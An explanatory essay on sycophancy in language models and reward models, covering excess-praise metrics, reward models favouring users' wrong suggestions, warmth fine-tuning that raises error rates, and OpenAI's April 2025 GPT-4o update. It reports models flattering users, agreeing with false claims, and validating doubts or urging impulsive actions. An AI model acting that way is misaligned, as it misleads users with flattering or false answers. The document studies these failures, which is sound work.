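Suppose a user writes, "My tomato seedlings keep dying and I'm gutted. I water them three times a day, but I think they need more." A plain answer might be, "The seedlings are probably getting too much water. Let the top of the soil dry out before you water them again." Each version in the table changes one part of this answer's tone.

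| Part of tone | New version | What changes besides the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting and exclamation marks | "Hi there! The seedlings are probably getting too much water! Let the top of the soil dry out before you water them again!" | Nothing |
| Praise | "You're clearly a gifted gardener. The seedlings are probably getting too much water. Let the top of the soil dry out before you water them again." | Adds a claim about the user, with no evidence for it |
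| Acknowledgement of feeling | "It's disheartening to lose plants you've grown from seed. They are probably getting too much water. Let the top of the soil dry out before you water them again." | Offers sympathy, with the same advice |
| Agreement | "You're right, the seedlings need more water. Water them five times a day." | Reverses the diagnosis and the advice |

Deleting a few words or marks from any of the first three versions restores the plain answer, but deleting "You're right" from the last one still leaves advice that will kill the seedlings.

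Sympathy can also turn into agreement. A reader who is told kindly that overwatering "may be part of the problem" could conclude that the watering is mostly fine.

### Praise and what the user has earned

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues studied compliments separately from agreement in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), since a chatbot can give one without the other. They distinguish praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), of the process ("You thought through this carefully") and of the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). Praise of the outcome assesses the user's work, so it can be true or false, and it answers the user's question if they asked whether the argument is strong.

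The same compliment can suit one user and not another. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warmly congratulates a five-year-old on a simple sum, which is appropriate. It also writes "Great work!" to an engineer who has solved an equally simple problem. To capture the difference, the team compares the praise in a response with the praise that the situation warrants:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

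praise warranted = α / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁ × (quality − expected ability))))

Quality and expected ability run from 0 to 1, and the team estimates the other constants from human judgements. Suppose α is 1, β₀ is −1 and β₁ is 4, and both users give a correct answer, with a quality of 1. If the child's expected ability is 0.2 and the engineer's is 0.95, the warranted praise is 0.90 for the child and 0.31 for the engineer. A compliment of strength 0.6 is within bounds for the child but 0.29 too strong for the engineer.

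By this measure, 12.0 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1 per cent of GPT-5.4's and 32.3 per cent of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The rate depended heavily on the subject. Claude's was 0.3 per cent on chemistry questions and 41.9 per cent on moral reasoning, where weak contributions are harder to identify.

The measure ranked an excessive response above an acceptable one 91.9 per cent of the time, compared with 70.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. Some of that lead is expected because the researchers fitted the constants to their own annotations and tested them on others by the same people. Two experienced schoolteachers who had no part in the project agreed only moderately with each other (0.581 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less with the researchers (0.454 on average). Still, a reward that penalised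 all praise equally would lower the score of the reply to the five-year-old.

### Agreement with a user who is wrong

To test how reward models treat agreement, Fein and colleagues added a suggestion to each question, in the form "I think the answer is" followed by a right or wrong option. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when there was no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24 per cent (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63 per cent (DeBERTa) of cases. AllenAI's model, one of the newer ones, did so in 58 per cent.

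When the suggestion was right, agreement ranged from 60 per cent for DeBERTa to nearly 100 per cent for AllenAI's model. DeBERTa therefore agreed with right and wrong users about equally often, even on questions it had got right without help.

The researchers then projected out a direction for agreement, as they had done for verbosity and hedging. The table averages their results over four sets of questions. The last two columns cover questions that the reward model got wrong on its own, where a user's correct suggestion could help.

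| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user, before | After | Accepts a right user's help, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

In every model, the correction reduced helpful agreement more than harmful agreement. AllenAI's model lost about two thirds of its helpful agreement for almost no benefit, and on math questions its harmful agreement rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent.

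A single adjustment for agreement struggles to remove sycophancy while keeping the cases where agreement leads to the right answer. Suppose agreeing with the user adds one point to an answer's score. On one question, the right answer would otherwise score half a point higher, but the user suggests the wrong one, which then wins by half a point. On another, the wrong answer would otherwise score half a point higher, but the user suggests the right one, which then wins by half a point. Removing the extra point corrects the first result but makes the second one wrong. Whether agreement is sycophantic depends on whether the user is right, but the extra point is the same in both cases.

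Fein's direction separated agreement from disagreement, so one could object that it was bound to affect both wrongful and rightful agreement. A direction that separated those two would be a better target. The team looked for one by training simple linear classifiers on the reward models' final layer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77 at telling wrongful from rightful agreement, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 at telling concise from verbose answers. The final layer of these models therefore has no clean "sycophancy direction" to remove.

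Chat models seem to have separate internal directions for wrongful agreement, rightful agreement and praise in their middle layers. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared these directions in Qwen3-30B. In the early layers, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.07, though they moved somewhat closer again from layer 30. Praise had its own direction throughout. When the team strengthened the wrongful-agreement direction, wrongful agreement changed by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers. The larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point.

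This is the best evidence that sycophancy has removable parts, but most of the experiments used sums and simple facts that the model could answer correctly without a suggestion. The direction may therefore partly reflect that the model is contradicting an answer it would otherwise give, a signal that can't exist when the model has no idea who is right. The praise was also easier to separate than a compliment that is itself the verdict, because the team inserted it independently of the answer.

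A non-linear method could let the value of agreement depend on the circumstances. A developer could score both answers with the user's suggestion deleted from the prompt, and give the suggestion weight only if the scores were close. The method could also give more weight to what users are in a position to know, such as which tablets they took this morning, than to their guess at a capital city. A developer could instead apply a correction in the middle layers, if reward models keep the distinction there as chat models do. Each of these would still fail when a reward model is confidently wrong.

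### Training a model to be warm

Tone and accuracy may be linked in the language model itself as well as in reward models, but the evidence on language models conflicts. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on 3,667 chatbot responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer tone. They instructed GPT-4o to keep the exact meaning and factual accuracy, and compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. If tone and substance were independent, the trained models should have become friendlier and stayed as accurate.

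The warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent on these tests. The gap also depended on what the user had added to the question.

| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
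|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026, same title) gives an example of how such an error can start. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

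Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The most important control used the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Three models trained on these had error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them, also tended to raise errors, though less consistently.

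Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control that the earlier study lacked. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained one set of models on the original answers and another on warm versions of them. They trained a third set on 4,803 warm answers to questions that resembled the tests. The table shows average accuracy on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used, which cover trivia, common misconceptions and medicine.

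| Model | Before training | Unchanged answers | Warm answers | Warm answers to test-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% | 62.7% |

Training on unchanged answers did about as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between casual conversations and test questions, not warmth.

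The two studies are easier to reconcile than you would expect from their titles. Shi tested only small models, and there were already hints in Ibrahim's results that fine-tuning harms small models more. The unchanged answers also came from an old version of ChatGPT, so a newer model may lose accuracy just by imitating them. In the larger models, the cold control is still good evidence that something about the warm answers did harm. But cold answers are not neutral, and neither team ran both controls on the same models, which is the obvious next experiment.

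In the last column of the table, the models became warmer and lost almost no accuracy, which suggests that style can be separated from substance. However, practice on similar questions could have hidden a loss. The same training also lowered all three models' honesty scores on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller drops could be chance. Models trained on the same questions in a tone matched to the task (direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, warm for emotional support) did better on this test than the uniformly warm ones. But a firm answer to a mistaken user presumably also corrects the mistake, so this training may have changed what the models assert as well as how they sound.

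Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment whose reward included terms for empathy, length and response quality. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty about beliefs fell. This was a single run on one 7-billion-parameter model, so the result is only suggestive, but it is the most direct test here of what happens when a reward favours warmth.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a much larger case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

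OpenAI attributes the change to adjustments that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the adjustments together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

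OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how adding a reasonable signal can reverse a ranking. In it, a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw.

| Answer | Primary reward | User rating | Total with ratings at half weight | Total with ratings at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.50 |

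The primary reward prefers the honest answer throughout. At full weight, the ratings outvote it.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI says that sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Thinking of the change as one of tone and style probably made it easier to overlook that the model was also giving worse advice.

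Users' approval of a validating response is weak evidence that the response is good. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviews three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Validation from a chatbot changed participants' judgements of who was responsible in a conflict and their intentions to repair it, yet participants preferred the validating models. Training a model with a reward model that matched these preferences would make it more sycophantic.

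### When tone is part of the service

A reward that scored only the claims in a response and ignored its tone would fail users for whom tone is much of a reply's value. If a user writes that their mother died last night and that they don't know what to do with themselves, a list of the steps for registering a death would be a poor reply even if every claim in it were correct.

Bad news is a less extreme case, because the facts matter as much as the manner. A chatbot explaining a biopsy report that found cancer has to say so. It can do this bluntly in the first three words, or it can give a sentence of warning first and offer to go through the treatment options one at a time. A patient may take in more of the second version, so the difference in tone is part of the answer's substance.

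Vennemeyer's 2026 paper cites psychological research that links praising children's effort with greater persistence, and praising their cleverness with a sense of worth that depends on success. "You kept going when it got hard" and "You're so clever" are about equally warm, so a reward that ignores tone would give them the same score, as would a reward for warmth in general.

There is some evidence that warmth improves answers to mental-health questions. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, training on warm answers raised Llama's average score on a test of such questions from 3.47 to 4.28, while training on unchanged answers lowered it to 3.25. However, GPT-4o did the scoring, and the gain may only reflect a bias toward warm language. A kind manner also does not guarantee that a distressed user gets help. When Shi and colleagues added expressions of emotion to medical questions, the original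 Llama model's accuracy fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering.

Defenders of separability can accept all this and still argue that tone can be scored separately. Exclamation marks and most compliments are easy to delete, so a developer could strip them from both answers before a reward model compares them, or tell a language model judge to ignore them. For the grieving user, the developer could first reject any answer with a false claim and then rank the rest by how well their tone suits the request. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of answers with similar facts but different degrees of empathy, and people usually agreed on which was more empathetic, even though they used the rating scale very differently. Cho's experiments showed that friendliness can bring other qualities with it, which calls for careful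 rewriting but doesn't prove that the facts must change.

Greetings, stock compliments and much of the sympathy in a response can plausibly be separated from its substance. But as with repetition, removing them before scoring doesn't discourage the model from producing them. A developer who wants less flattery has to penalise it, which means deciding how much praise each user has earned.

Deleting praise works less well when the user has asked for a verdict. If a beginner shares a short story and asks whether it is any good, "This is a lovely piece of work" both sets the tone and answers the question. A judge told to ignore praise would have to ignore that answer, and would need to read the story to check whether the praise was accurate.
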